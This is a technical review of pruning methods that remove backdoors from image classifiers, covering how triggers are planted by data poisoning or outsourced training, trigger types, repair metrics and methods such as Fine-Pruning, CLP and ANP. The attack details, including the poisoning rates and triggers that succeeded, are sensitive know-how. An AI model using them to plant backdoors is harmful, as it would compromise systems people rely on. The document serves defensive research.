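# Pruning as a Defence Against Backdoored Image Classifiers: Why Results Differ Across Architectures and Attacks

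## Backdoored image classifiers and how a repair is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A backdoor is a second behaviour that someone has trained into the network without its owner's knowledge. When a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the network returns a label the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. The network still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, so testing it on them does not reveal the backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. Their backdoored network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

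Pruning, the deletion of parts of a trained network, began as a way to make networks smaller and run them with less computation. A defender uses it to find and delete the parts that carry a backdoor's hidden behaviour while keeping the classifier working. Results vary widely, and a method that removes the backdoor from one network with almost no loss of accuracy can leave it in place or ruin the classifier on another network or against another trigger.

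### How a backdoor gets in

In the simplest attack the attacker touches only the training data. He takes some training images, adds the trigger, changes their labels to the target class and puts them back. Whoever then trains the network on the mixture is solving two problems at once, as Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, write it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c} L(f_\theta(x),y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,t)\in D_b} L(f_\theta(\hat x),t)$$

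Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ is the training loss, $D_c$ contains the clean images with their true labels $y$, and $D_b$ contains the triggered images $\hat x$ with the target label $t$. Every triggered image has the target label, so learning to associate the two lowers the loss, and ordinary training will do so. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger.

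Gu and colleagues first did this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and they trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor. Each backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits.

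An attacker can succeed with much less knowledge and access. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor the training set and can add only a handful of images, such as an insider on a data collection team. They attacked a face recognition system with around 600,000 training images. With about 50 poisoned images, the network misidentified over 90% of people wearing a certain pair of glasses as the target person. Five were enough when the attacker only needed the system to misidentify one particular photograph and slightly noisy copies of it.

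The attacker's other route is to control training itself. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a network design to an outside trainer and accepts the finished weights if they reach an agreed accuracy on a private set of test images. The trainer may poison the data, change the training settings or write weights by hand. A user who downloads a trained network from a public repository takes the same risk. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a survey and benchmark of repair methods by Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights. Dunnett and colleagues call the two threat models data poisoning and outsourced training. An attacker who controls training can also shape what the network computes internally, and Li and colleagues found such backdoors generally harder to remove.

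Dunnett and colleagues assume the same defender in all their tests, in a position that suits the stronger attacker. The defender has the network's weights and a small set of trusted, clean images, but has no triggered image and does not know what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. Li and colleagues use 500 clean images in their experiments, which is 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes). Other defences search a training set for poisoned images or try to reconstruct the trigger. A repair has to change the network so that the trigger stops working but the network can still do its ordinary task.

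### Channels, and what pruning deletes

Most image classifiers of this kind consist largely of convolutional layers, which are made up of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image and produces one number at each position. The first layer of the MNIST network that Gu and colleagues used has 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels. Each filter turns a 28 × 28 image into a 24 × 24 grid of numbers, and the filter and its grid together are called a channel. The second layer has 32 filters, each of which reads all 16 channels. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers to more complex shapes. In many papers on pruning, "neuron" means a channel, although strictly a neuron is one cell of the grid and all the neurons in a channel share a filter.

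Between the filter and the next layer, many networks insert batch normalisation. With $a_k$ for the channels coming in, $W_{c,k}$ for the weights and $b_c$ for the bias, the output of channel $c$ is

$$z_c = \sum_k W_{c,k} * a_k + b_c, \qquad a'_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\gamma_c\,\frac{z_c-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}+\beta_c\right)$$

The star stands for the sliding operation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, the network stores the channel's mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and learns the scale $\gamma_c$ and the bias $\beta_c$. If the training data contained triggered images, the stored statistics include them too, and one of the pruning rules uses this.

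Pruning a channel means multiplying its output by zero. More generally, a mask assigns each channel a number $m_c$ between 0 and 1, and the network passes on $m_c a'_c$ instead of $a'_c$. Some methods score the channels and set the mask to zero for the suspicious ones, while others learn the mask by optimisation. If a defender zeroes only the filter and its bias $b_c$ and leaves batch normalisation unchanged, the channel still sends a constant, $\max(0,\ \beta_c-\gamma_c\mu_c/\sigma_c)$, to every position in the next layer.

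### The hypothesis behind pruning

Deleting channels can repair a network only if the backdoor sits in channels that the network does not need for its ordinary task. The idea goes back to observations Gu and colleagues made inside their networks. On MNIST, the first layer contained filters that seemed to only detect the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic sign networks, and suspected that this was partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network assembles its trigger detector over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, however, they found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present.

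They also tested whether those neurons drive the backdoor. They took a backdoored network for American traffic signs, retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, and measured 74.9% accuracy on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Multiplying the suspect neurons' input weights by 20 before retraining lowered accuracy to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered signs. A factor of 100 lowered it to 59.4% and 30.8%. The drop on triggered signs shows that the neurons drive the backdoor, but the drop on clean signs suggests that they also play some part in reading ordinary signs.

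Later authors allow for this. Li and colleagues split a network's weights into a clean part and a backdoor part and state that the two may overlap. Dunnett and colleagues looked at published measurements of how much each channel's output changes when the trigger appears. Most channels change somewhat, and they do not form two separate clusters. Dunnett and colleagues take this as a sign that pruning may not be the best strategy.

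It seems safest to treat the hypothesis as a matter of degree that can vary with the network and the attack. When few channels serve both clean classification and the backdoor, some set of channels can be pruned to remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. When many channels are shared, the defender must either lose accuracy by pruning them or leave the backdoor in place.

### Kinds of trigger

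Dunnett and colleagues sort triggers by coverage, consistency and mode. Coverage is local if the trigger changes a small part of the image and global if it changes most of it. Consistency is fixed (which they call static) if every image gets the same trigger, and varying (dynamic) if the trigger depends on the image. Mode is how the trigger alters the image. A replacement trigger overwrites pixels, an additive trigger adds a pattern to them, and a warping trigger moves them.

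These are the attacks that come up most often in tests of pruning:

- BadNets: the attacker overwrites a small block of pixels, such as a 3 × 3 white square in a corner, with the same pattern in every image (local, fixed, replacement).
- Trojan: the attacker stamps on a fixed watermark, which in the original version of the attack he computes from a network he already holds (local, fixed).
- Blend: the attacker mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image (global, fixed, additive).
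- SIG: the attacker adds faint stripes in the shape of a sine wave to images of the target class and leaves their labels alone (global, fixed, additive).
- Clean-label, or label-consistent: the attacker makes images of the target class hard to recognise, adds a fixed patch and keeps the correct labels.
- Input-aware, also called Dynamic: a generator, trained together with the classifier, draws a different patch-like pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image does not work on another (local, varying, replacement).
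- WaNet: the attacker bends the whole image very slightly (global, varying, warping).
- SSBA, the sample-specific backdoor attack: an auto-encoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, hides a short string in each picture and leaves a faint residue that differs from picture to picture (global, varying, additive).
- Feature collision: the attacker optimises images that look like the target class but produce, inside the network, the features of an image from another class (varying).

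Benchmarks also use two additive triggers called LF and BPP. LF is smooth, and the attacker filters out the high-frequency traces that reveal other triggers. BPP is barely perceptible, varies by image, and requires the attacker to control training.

For the Blend attack, Chen and colleagues compute the triggered image as $\hat x = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $k$ is the added picture (a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise) and $\alpha$ sets how visible it is. The attack succeeds more often as $\alpha$ grows, so an attacker can poison the training set with a faint trigger that an inspector would miss and use a stronger one after training.

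The SIG trigger, in the notation of *UltraClean* (2023), a paper on training networks that resist backdoors, is

$$T(i,j) = \Delta\,\sin(2\pi j f/m)$$

for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of an image with $m$ columns. The value depends only on the column, hence the vertical stripes. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, used strength $\Delta=20$ and frequency $f=6$ on traffic signs. They too found that a stronger signal at test time improves the attack.

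In a clean-label attack, the attacker makes images of the target class harder to recognise before adding the patch. Otherwise, the network could recognise them by their content and ignore the patch. *UltraClean* describes one method, in which a generative model blends an image of the target class with an image from another class. Another method is to add adversarial noise, small pixel changes computed to confuse a classifier. Both methods make the patch the most reliable cue in the image.

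Papers do not always classify these attacks the same way. In the *Supplementary Material* of *BackdoorBench*, a widely used test suite, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe WaNet's warp as fixed, whereas Dunnett and colleagues list the attack as varying by image. Both can be right, because the same warp changes different pixel values in each image. Wu and colleagues also describe the clean-label attack in a way that amounts to feature collision. Li and colleagues put feature collision among the attacks that need control of training, while *UltraClean* presents a close relative, the hidden-trigger attack, as a way of producing poisoned data. A result "against feature collision" may therefore concern attackers with quite different capabilities.

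### Measuring a repair

Let $T$ be a set of test images $x$ with true labels $y$, let $T'$ be those images in $T$ whose true class is not the target $t$, and let $B(x)$ be the image with the trigger added. Clean accuracy (ACC), attack success rate (ASR) and recovery accuracy (RA) are then

$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{|\{x\in T: f(x)=y\}|}{|T|}$$

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{|\{x\in T': f(B(x))=t\}|}{|T'|} \qquad \mathrm{RA}=\frac{|\{x\in T': f(B(x))=y\}|}{|T'|}$$

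The ASR excludes images of the target class because a network without a backdoor should also classify them as $t$. Including them would give a flawless network an ASR of 10% if there were ten equally large classes. Some papers call recovery accuracy "robust accuracy."

Networks start from different levels of accuracy, so Dunnett and colleagues divide the losses by the clean accuracy before the repair. This gives the accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) and the recovery difference ratio (RDR):

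$$\mathrm{ARR}=\frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{pre}-\mathrm{ACC}_{post}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{pre}} \qquad \mathrm{RDR}=\frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{pre}-\mathrm{RA}_{post}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{pre}}$$

Zero is ideal for both. A triggered image cannot receive both the target label and its true label, so ASR and recovery accuracy (RA) add up to at most 1. The remainder is the share of triggered images assigned to another wrong class. Wu and colleagues interpret their plots on this basis, expecting RA to rise by as much as ASR falls in a proper repair.

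A low ASR alone does not show that a repair worked. Suppose a test set has ten classes with 1,000 images each, and a backdoored network with target class 0 has a clean accuracy of 93% and an ASR of 100%. A defender prunes the network so heavily that it classifies every image as class 7. To compute the ASR, an evaluator adds the trigger to the 9,000 images from classes 1 to 9. The network classifies none of them as class 0, so the ASR is 0%, the best possible score. But the network is useless, because it classifies only the 1,000 images of class 7 correctly. Its clean accuracy is 10%, and its ARR is (93 − 10)/93, or 0.89.

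The table sets this network beside other outcomes, all equally invented.

| Network after the repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | Recovery accuracy | ARR | RDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "class 7" | 10% | 0% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Guesses at random | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Still confused by the trigger | 90% | 2% | 35% | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Well repaired | 91% | 2% | 88% | 0.02 | 0.05 |

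Clean accuracy alone is enough to rule out the first two networks. The network in the third row would pass if judged only by clean accuracy and ASR. The attacker can no longer make it predict class 0, but the trigger still makes it misclassify 63% of triggered images as some other class. These errors can also be dangerous, as when a car misreads a stop sign as a warning sign. Only recovery accuracy distinguishes this network from the one in the fourth row.

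A defender in practice cannot make that comparison, because she has clean images but no trigger. Of these measures, she can compute only clean accuracy and the ARR. Dunnett and colleagues point out that she therefore cannot tune a method's settings for anything except clean accuracy. The other measures can be computed only in experiments where the researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

Published results also include ruined networks. Li and colleagues tested Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), a method that learns a mask, on a CIFAR-10 network backdoored with 250 BadNets images. (Their table lists the rate as 0.05%, but 250 of 50,000 is 0.5%.) The ASR fell from 99.18% to 0, but clean accuracy also fell, from 92.36% to 14.42%, an ARR of 0.84.

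ASR is even more misleading in the paper's test on German traffic signs with the SIG trigger, where it ranks the methods in the wrong order. ANP reduced the ASR to 0, while the paper's own method, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, reduced it only to 5.74%. But ANP also cut accuracy on clean signs from 96.33% to 22.89%, whereas Reconstructive Neuron Pruning kept it at 94.91%.

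## Pruning methods that score each channel

A defender without triggered images needs another way to identify the channels that carry the backdoor. Scoring methods give each channel a number and prune the channels with the most suspicious scores. Each score relies on an observation about how backdoored networks behave, so a method can fail on networks or attacks where that observation does not hold.

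### Activity on clean images

Gu and colleagues had found neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a defence on this finding in *Fine-Pruning*. They reasoned that a network needs spare capacity to learn a backdoor without getting worse at its ordinary task, so the backdoor probably sits in channels that are inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer, and prunes the channels one at a time, least active first, until accuracy on clean images falls below a set limit.

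Liu and colleagues tried this on three networks: a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic sign recogniser triggered by a Post-it note. With the loss of accuracy limited to 4 percentage points, pruning alone reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic sign figures are on a different scale because that attacker wanted any wrong label, not one target class. Liu and colleagues computed the ASR in that case as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs, so any mistake on a triggered sign raises it.

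Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first removed channels that were idle on all images, which changed neither accuracy nor ASR. The second removed channels that responded only to the trigger, and ASR dropped sharply, but only once 68% to 82% of the layer's channels were gone. The last removed channels that clean images use, and accuracy began to fall. A defender without the trigger cannot measure ASR, so she has to prune until accuracy reaches the allowed limit and rely on ASR having dropped by then.

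The assumption that the backdoor uses idle channels can fail. To test it, Liu and colleagues designed an attack that trains the backdoor into channels the ordinary task already uses and leaves the idle ones in the network as decoys. Pruning then removes the decoys first. On the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the ASR dropped. On the speech network, reducing the ASR to 13% caused a 55% loss of accuracy, compared with a 4% loss to reach the same ASR against the earlier attack.

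Their solution was to prune the network and then fine-tune it by training it a little further on clean images. Each step handles a case that the other misses. Fine-tuning cannot change a channel that outputs zero on every clean image, because the channel receives no gradient, but pruning will remove it. If the attacker moves the backdoor into channels that are active on clean images, pruning misses it, but fine-tuning changes those channels' weights.

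| ASR after repair | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning | Fine-Pruning against the decoy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 13% | 43.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 36.6% |

On the face recognition network, fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor, so only the other two networks provide evidence for combining pruning with fine-tuning. Fine-Pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but later authors found it much less effective against newer triggers.

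A later paper, *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), proposes a seemingly opposite rule: remove the last-layer channels with the highest peak activation, because the trigger raised those peaks in an AlexNet network for German traffic signs. The two rules are compatible if a backdoor channel activates weakly on clean images and strongly on triggered ones, but they need different data. The 2020 rule's threshold starts at the highest activation that any clean image produced (about 32.3) and is gradually lowered. No clean image activates a channel above that starting point, so the defender needs triggered images or has to lower the threshold until it also catches channels that ordinary images activate strongly.

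### A mismatch in the stored statistics

Training also leaves a trace of the backdoor in the stored batch normalisation statistics, which are computed from triggered as well as clean images. If a channel responds very differently to the trigger, its stored mean and standard deviation will differ from those a defender measures on clean images alone. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, plotted the values that channels of a backdoored ResNet-18 produce before ReLU. Clean and triggered images gave nearly the same bell-shaped curve in an ordinary channel, but two separate humps in a backdoor channel.

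Their method, BN statistics-based pruning (BNP), treats the stored and the measured values as two normal distributions and scores the channel by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. With $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ for the stored mean and standard deviation, and $m_c$ and $s_c$ for those on clean images, the score is

$$D_c=\log\frac{\sigma_c}{s_c}+\frac{s_c^2+(m_c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}-\frac12$$

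A channel's score is zero when the two distributions agree. The defender prunes the channels with the largest scores. In BackdoorBench, the setting $u$ determines how large a score must be for a channel to be pruned.

The score depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned. For example, a hypothetical channel's output might average 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 25, or 3.25, so the score is 0.28. At a rate of 1%, the stored mean is 0.05, the variance is 1.25 and the score is 0.012. The channel reacts to the trigger just as strongly, but its score is about 23 times smaller. Sampling error alone can produce a score of that size when there are only a few dozen clean values.

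Zheng and colleagues state that their method works only if the trigger greatly shifts the average output of backdoor channels and leaves that of the others nearly unchanged. Their plots show the highest value in each channel's grid, but their score relies on batch normalisation, which averages over every position. A patch of a few pixels alters few positions in the early layers, so it could raise the highest value a great deal and barely move the stored mean. The method also requires batch normalisation layers whose statistics come from the poisoned training.

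The same paper offers a second score, entropy, for a defender who has the poisoned training set. Entropy measures spread and unpredictability. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so a distribution with two humps has less. The defender rescales each channel's values to unit variance over the whole training set and prunes the channels with the lowest entropy.

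### Sensitivity computed from the weights

Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) needs no images at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the fact that a small trigger can overturn the network's decision, so some channels must react strongly to small changes in the picture. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number $L$ for which

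$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the worst-case ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it.

Computing it exactly for a channel deep in a network is hard, but there is a simple upper bound. A linear layer with weights $W$ can stretch a difference by at most its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}(W)$, and ReLU never stretches a difference. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, this gives

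$$L_k^{(l)}\;\le\;\sigma_{\max}\big(W_k^{(l)}\big)\prod_{i<l}\sigma_{\max}\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

The product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in the layer, so it drops out when the defender compares them, and the score is just $\sigma_{\max}(W_k^{(l)})$. To compute it, she first folds batch normalisation into the filter by multiplying the weights by $\gamma_c/\sigma_c$. She then arranges the weights as a matrix with one row for each input channel and one column for each position in the filter's grid. This matrix is a cheap stand-in for the much larger one that describes the full sliding operation. (For a depthwise convolution it has only one row.) CLP prunes a channel if its score is higher than

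$$\text{mean}+u\times\text{standard deviation}$$

of the scores in its layer.

The paper compares the score with the average change in a channel's output when the trigger appears, which only an experimenter can measure. On a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, the two correlated strongly, and most of the channels with extreme changes also had abnormally high scores. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP with $u=3$ reduced the average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered accuracy by 0.67 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, CLP with $u=5$ reduced the average ASR from 97.47% to 1.89% and lowered accuracy by 1.04 points. Repairing a CIFAR-10 network took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

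CLP fails if the backdoor channels do not have unusually large weights for their layer. In the paper's tests, the clean-label attack came closest to this. Zheng and colleagues suggest that its channels stand out less. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data, CLP left an ASR of about 10%. (The paper's table lists that figure under a rate of 10%, but the text and the main results indicate that the labels are swapped.) The best value of $u$ also varied with the network. It was about 9 for VGG-16, but that value did not work on the other networks. Values between 3 and 4 did reasonably well across the ResNet, VGG and SENet families, in tests with BadNets only.

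#### How much the threshold can prune

A threshold of this form has limits that follow from arithmetic alone, so they apply to any network. The calculation below does not come from the CLP paper.

Cantelli's inequality is a general result about how many numbers in a set can lie far above their mean. At most a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+u^2}$$

of them can be $u$ or more standard deviations above it. For $u=3$ this is 10%, and for $u=5$ it is 3.8%. The narrowest convolutional layers in ResNet-18 have 64 channels, so with $u=3$ CLP can remove at most six channels from each of them. If more than six carry the backdoor, some will remain.

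High scores can also keep each other below the pruning threshold, because they raise both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose six of the 64 channels share one high score and the other 58 share a low one. The six lie 3.11 standard deviations above the mean, and CLP prunes them all. If seven channels share the high score, they lie only 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, and CLP prunes none of them.

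In narrow layers, even a single extreme channel is not pruned. Suppose a layer has eight channels, seven with a score of 1 and one with a score of 3. The mean is 10/8, or 1.25. The variance is (7 × 0.25² + 1.75²)/8, or 0.4375, so the standard deviation is 0.661 and the threshold is 1.25 + 3 × 0.661, or 3.23. The outlier is kept because it lies only 1.75/0.661, or 2.65, standard deviations above the mean. With a score of 300 it would still lie 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the outlier's distance from the mean.

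In a layer of $K$ channels, no channel's score can be more than $\sqrt{K-1}$ standard deviations above the layer's mean. With $u=3$, CLP therefore cannot prune anything from a layer with ten or fewer channels. With $u=9$, the setting that worked best on VGG-16, CLP can only prune layers with more than 82 channels, so it leaves that network's two 64-channel layers untouched.

### Responses to altered images

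A defender can also provoke each channel and watch what happens to the network's answers. Huang and Bu (2023), in *Adversarial Feature Map Pruning for Backdoor*, do this with a method called FMP. ("Feature map" is another word for a channel's output.) For every channel $i$ and every clean image $x$, the defender adds a little random noise to get $x'$ and then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that moves the channel's output furthest from its original value:

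$$x' \leftarrow x' + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla\,\|f_i(x)-f_i(x')\|^2\right)$$

The step size $\epsilon$ is 1/255, one level of brightness. The channel's score is the network's accuracy on the images altered for that channel. Huang and Bu assume that altering an image to excite a backdoor channel will act somewhat like the trigger and push the image towards the target class, so they treat a channel with low accuracy as suspicious. The defender prunes the lowest-scoring 1/64 of all channels and fine-tunes the rest.

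The score counts every misclassification, whether or not the wrong predictions are all the same class. A channel that is important for ordinary classification could therefore also score low, since disturbing it would cause mistakes too. Pruning only a small share of the channels limits the damage, and fine-tuning can repair some of it. When Huang and Bu pruned half the channels, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended at 65.57%, compared with 91.67% when they pruned the usual 1/64.

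FMP's reported averages over five attacks on CIFAR-10 were an ASR of 2.86% and a recovery accuracy of 87.40%. The defender had 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images, ten times what many other tests allow. How much of the repair is due to pruning depends on the attack. Against BadNets, fine-tuning alone reached an ASR of 1.51%, slightly better than FMP's 1.67%. Against Blend, fine-tuning alone left the ASR at 95.63%, while FMP reduced it to 6.44%, so the choice of channels evidently mattered for that attack.

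Gradient-based pruning assumes more about the defender and asks a more direct question. In Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, she can make a triggered copy of each of her clean images, using some method that reconstructs triggers. She gives the copies their true labels and computes the network's loss on them. The loss is high, because the network wants to answer with the target class. For each filter she then takes the gradient of this loss with respect to the filter's weights and averages the absolute values:

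$$\xi_{l,i}=\frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_{l,i}}\mathcal L\|_1}{\text{number of weights in the filter}}$$

The defender prunes the filter with the highest score, recomputes all the scores and repeats. Pruning stops when clean accuracy on held-out images drops below a limit, or when the loss on triggered images has not improved for a set number of rounds. The defender then fine-tunes the model on the clean and triggered images together, all with their true labels.

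Dunnett and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the method only if they can make a faithful copy of the trigger. The score is also an imperfect guide to which filters to prune, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the weights, while pruning sets them all to zero. To a first approximation, deleting a filter with weights $w$ and gradient $g$ changes the loss by $-\sum_j g_j w_j$. The score ignores the size of the weights and the signs in this sum, so a filter with a high score affects the loss, but deleting it may not help. Defenders can check the loss after each deletion to decide when to stop, but they can't use this check to decide whether to prune a filter in the first place.

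With 100 clean images per class, the method's results on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18 varied widely by attack. The average ASR was 7.30% for BadNets, 3.33% for Blend and 1.85% for LF. For BPP it was 43.55%, with a standard deviation of about 30 points over five runs, whereas fine-tuning without pruning reduced the ASR to 2.41%. On a VGG-19, the method left an ASR of 26.22% for BadNets and 6.45% for LF. The reduction for LF was small because the attack had succeeded on only 13.07% of triggered images before the defence.

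### Filters that are too large for their job

Weight decay, a common training setting, pulls all weights towards zero, so filters that contribute little tend to stay small. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, use this to look for filters with large weights that do little for clean images. They measured how much deleting a filter raised the loss on clean images and the attacker's loss on triggered images. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters that were equally important to the ordinary task, presumably because the extra weight was used to respond to the trigger.

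Size alone makes a poor score, since a clean filter can be large because the network needs it. The defender therefore optimises a mask in which keeping a filter has a price proportional to its size:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]}\; L_{\text{clean}}(m)+\lambda\sum_c \|W_c\|_2\, m_c$$

A large filter is kept only if removing it would hurt clean accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping it. Li, Jiang and Yi found that this worked against BadNets and WaNet but failed against DFST and LIRA, two advanced attacks whose backdoor filters can be small and hard to tell from useless ones.

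Two steps added to the method help separate backdoor filters from clean ones. Before learning the first mask, the defender trains a copy of the network to do worse on clean images while shrinking its weights. The clean filters shrink faster, so the backdoor filters stand out. Separately, she learns a second mask on the original network, with values between 1 and 2. Training this mask rewards enlarging filters as long as clean accuracy holds, which identifies the filters that the ordinary task depends on. She then adds the two masks and prunes the 30 filters with the lowest totals, well under 1% of the filters in a ResNet-18.

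On CIFAR-10 this reduced the average ASR over ten attacks to 4.03%, although it remained at 20.40% for DFST and 9.72% for LIRA. The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 2.19 points, but the average calculated from its table rows is 0.70, because the stated average before repair is too high. The repair worked less well when the training set contained only 250 poisoned images, leaving a BadNets ASR of 10.40% and reducing accuracy from 92.35% to 85.76%.

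CLP is also weak against backdoor filters with small weights, because a filter's largest singular value cannot exceed the overall size of its weights. In the same tests, attack success rates after CLP were 58.82% for DFST and 60.56% for LIRA.

### Whether there is a natural cut-off

All these methods must choose a cutoff in a ranking of channels. Dunnett and colleagues object in their survey that channels' reactions to the trigger form a continuum. If so, there is no obvious place for the cutoff.

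In the BNP paper, Zheng and colleagues measure a channel's sensitivity by how much the loss on triggered images, with their true labels, falls when they delete that channel alone. If the loss falls by more than a threshold $\tau$, they call it a backdoor channel. They prove that their score separates backdoor channels from the rest, but the proof assumes a wide gap between the two groups. Testing channels one at a time can also miss backdoor channels. If either of two channels is enough to activate the backdoor, deleting only one barely changes the loss, so both appear harmless.

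Measurements by Li, Jiang and Yi support the objection. In networks with six different backdoors, they found what they call hybrid filters, whose deletion hurt both the ordinary task and the backdoor. To get around this, they assume, without testing it, that each individual weight in a hybrid filter serves only one of the two tasks. Even if this is true, it does not help a defender who prunes whole channels.

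The best reply is probably that pruning can work without two clusters, as long as the channels that matter most to the backdoor come early in the ranking and matter little for clean images. Zheng and colleagues found evidence for this with CLP. As they lowered $u$ on a ResNet-18, the ASR fell rapidly to almost zero, long before clean accuracy began to drop. For Blend, any value from 3 to 5 gave much the same result. The clean-label attack had the narrowest margin, so $u$ had to be chosen more carefully. The reply fails for the decoy attack on Fine-Pruning, because the backdoor uses the same channels as clean images.

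It is less clear how well CLP's ranking works on other networks. Li, Jiang and Yi, who tuned each method for its best result, measured an ASR of 1.34% for BadNets after CLP on a ResNet-18, close to the original 1.38%. But on the similar PreActResNet-18, Huang and Bu measured 94.77% and Dunnett and colleagues measured 95.20%, both using BackdoorBench with default settings. Clean accuracy fell by only about a point in each case, so CLP may have ranked the wrong channels highest, or ranked the channels correctly but pruned too few. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by lowering $u$ step by step and measuring the ASR at each value, but a defender without the trigger cannot measure the ASR.

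## Pruning methods that learn which channels to keep

A defender can learn a mask over the channels instead of scoring them one at a time. An optimiser chooses all the mask values together, based on how well the masked network classifies the defender's clean images.

The defender needs a final mask of zeros and ones, since each channel is either kept or removed. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, count 4,810 channels in a ResNet-18, which makes it impossible to try all $2^{4810}$ combinations. The defender therefore allows values between 0 and 1 during the search. All mask values start at 1, which leaves the network unchanged. For each batch of clean images, she moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. At the end, she sets values below a threshold to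 0 and the rest to 1. The network's weights don't change. Wu and Wang argue that a few hundred images are enough because the mask has only 4,810 values, compared with the network's 11 million weights.

Minimising only the loss on clean images does not remove a backdoor because, as with fine-tuning, changing a channel that is inactive on those images does not lower the loss. When Wu and Wang tried this on a network with a BadNets backdoor, no mask value came close to 0 and the ASR stayed high throughout. A method that learns a mask must therefore make the backdoor affect the loss even when the trigger is absent. ANP perturbs the network's weights, Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) perturbs the images, and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) first destroys the network's ability to classify clean images.

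### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

In ANP the defender multiplies the weights of channel $k$ by $1+\delta_k$ and its bias by $1+\xi_k$. With $h$ for the outputs of the previous layer, the channel then produces

$$h_k=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((1+\delta_k)\,w_k\cdot h+(1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big)$$

She looks for the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that raise the loss on clean images the most, keeping each of them between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Wu and Wang set this budget at 0.4, so a channel's weights can shrink to 60% or grow to 140% of their size. The mask has to do well both with and without the disturbance:

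$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the clean set, and $\odot$ multiplies all of a channel's weights by that channel's number. The trade-off coefficient $\alpha$ is the weight given to ordinary accuracy, and the remaining $1-\alpha$ goes to accuracy under the disturbance. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which puts four fifths of the weight on the disturbed network.

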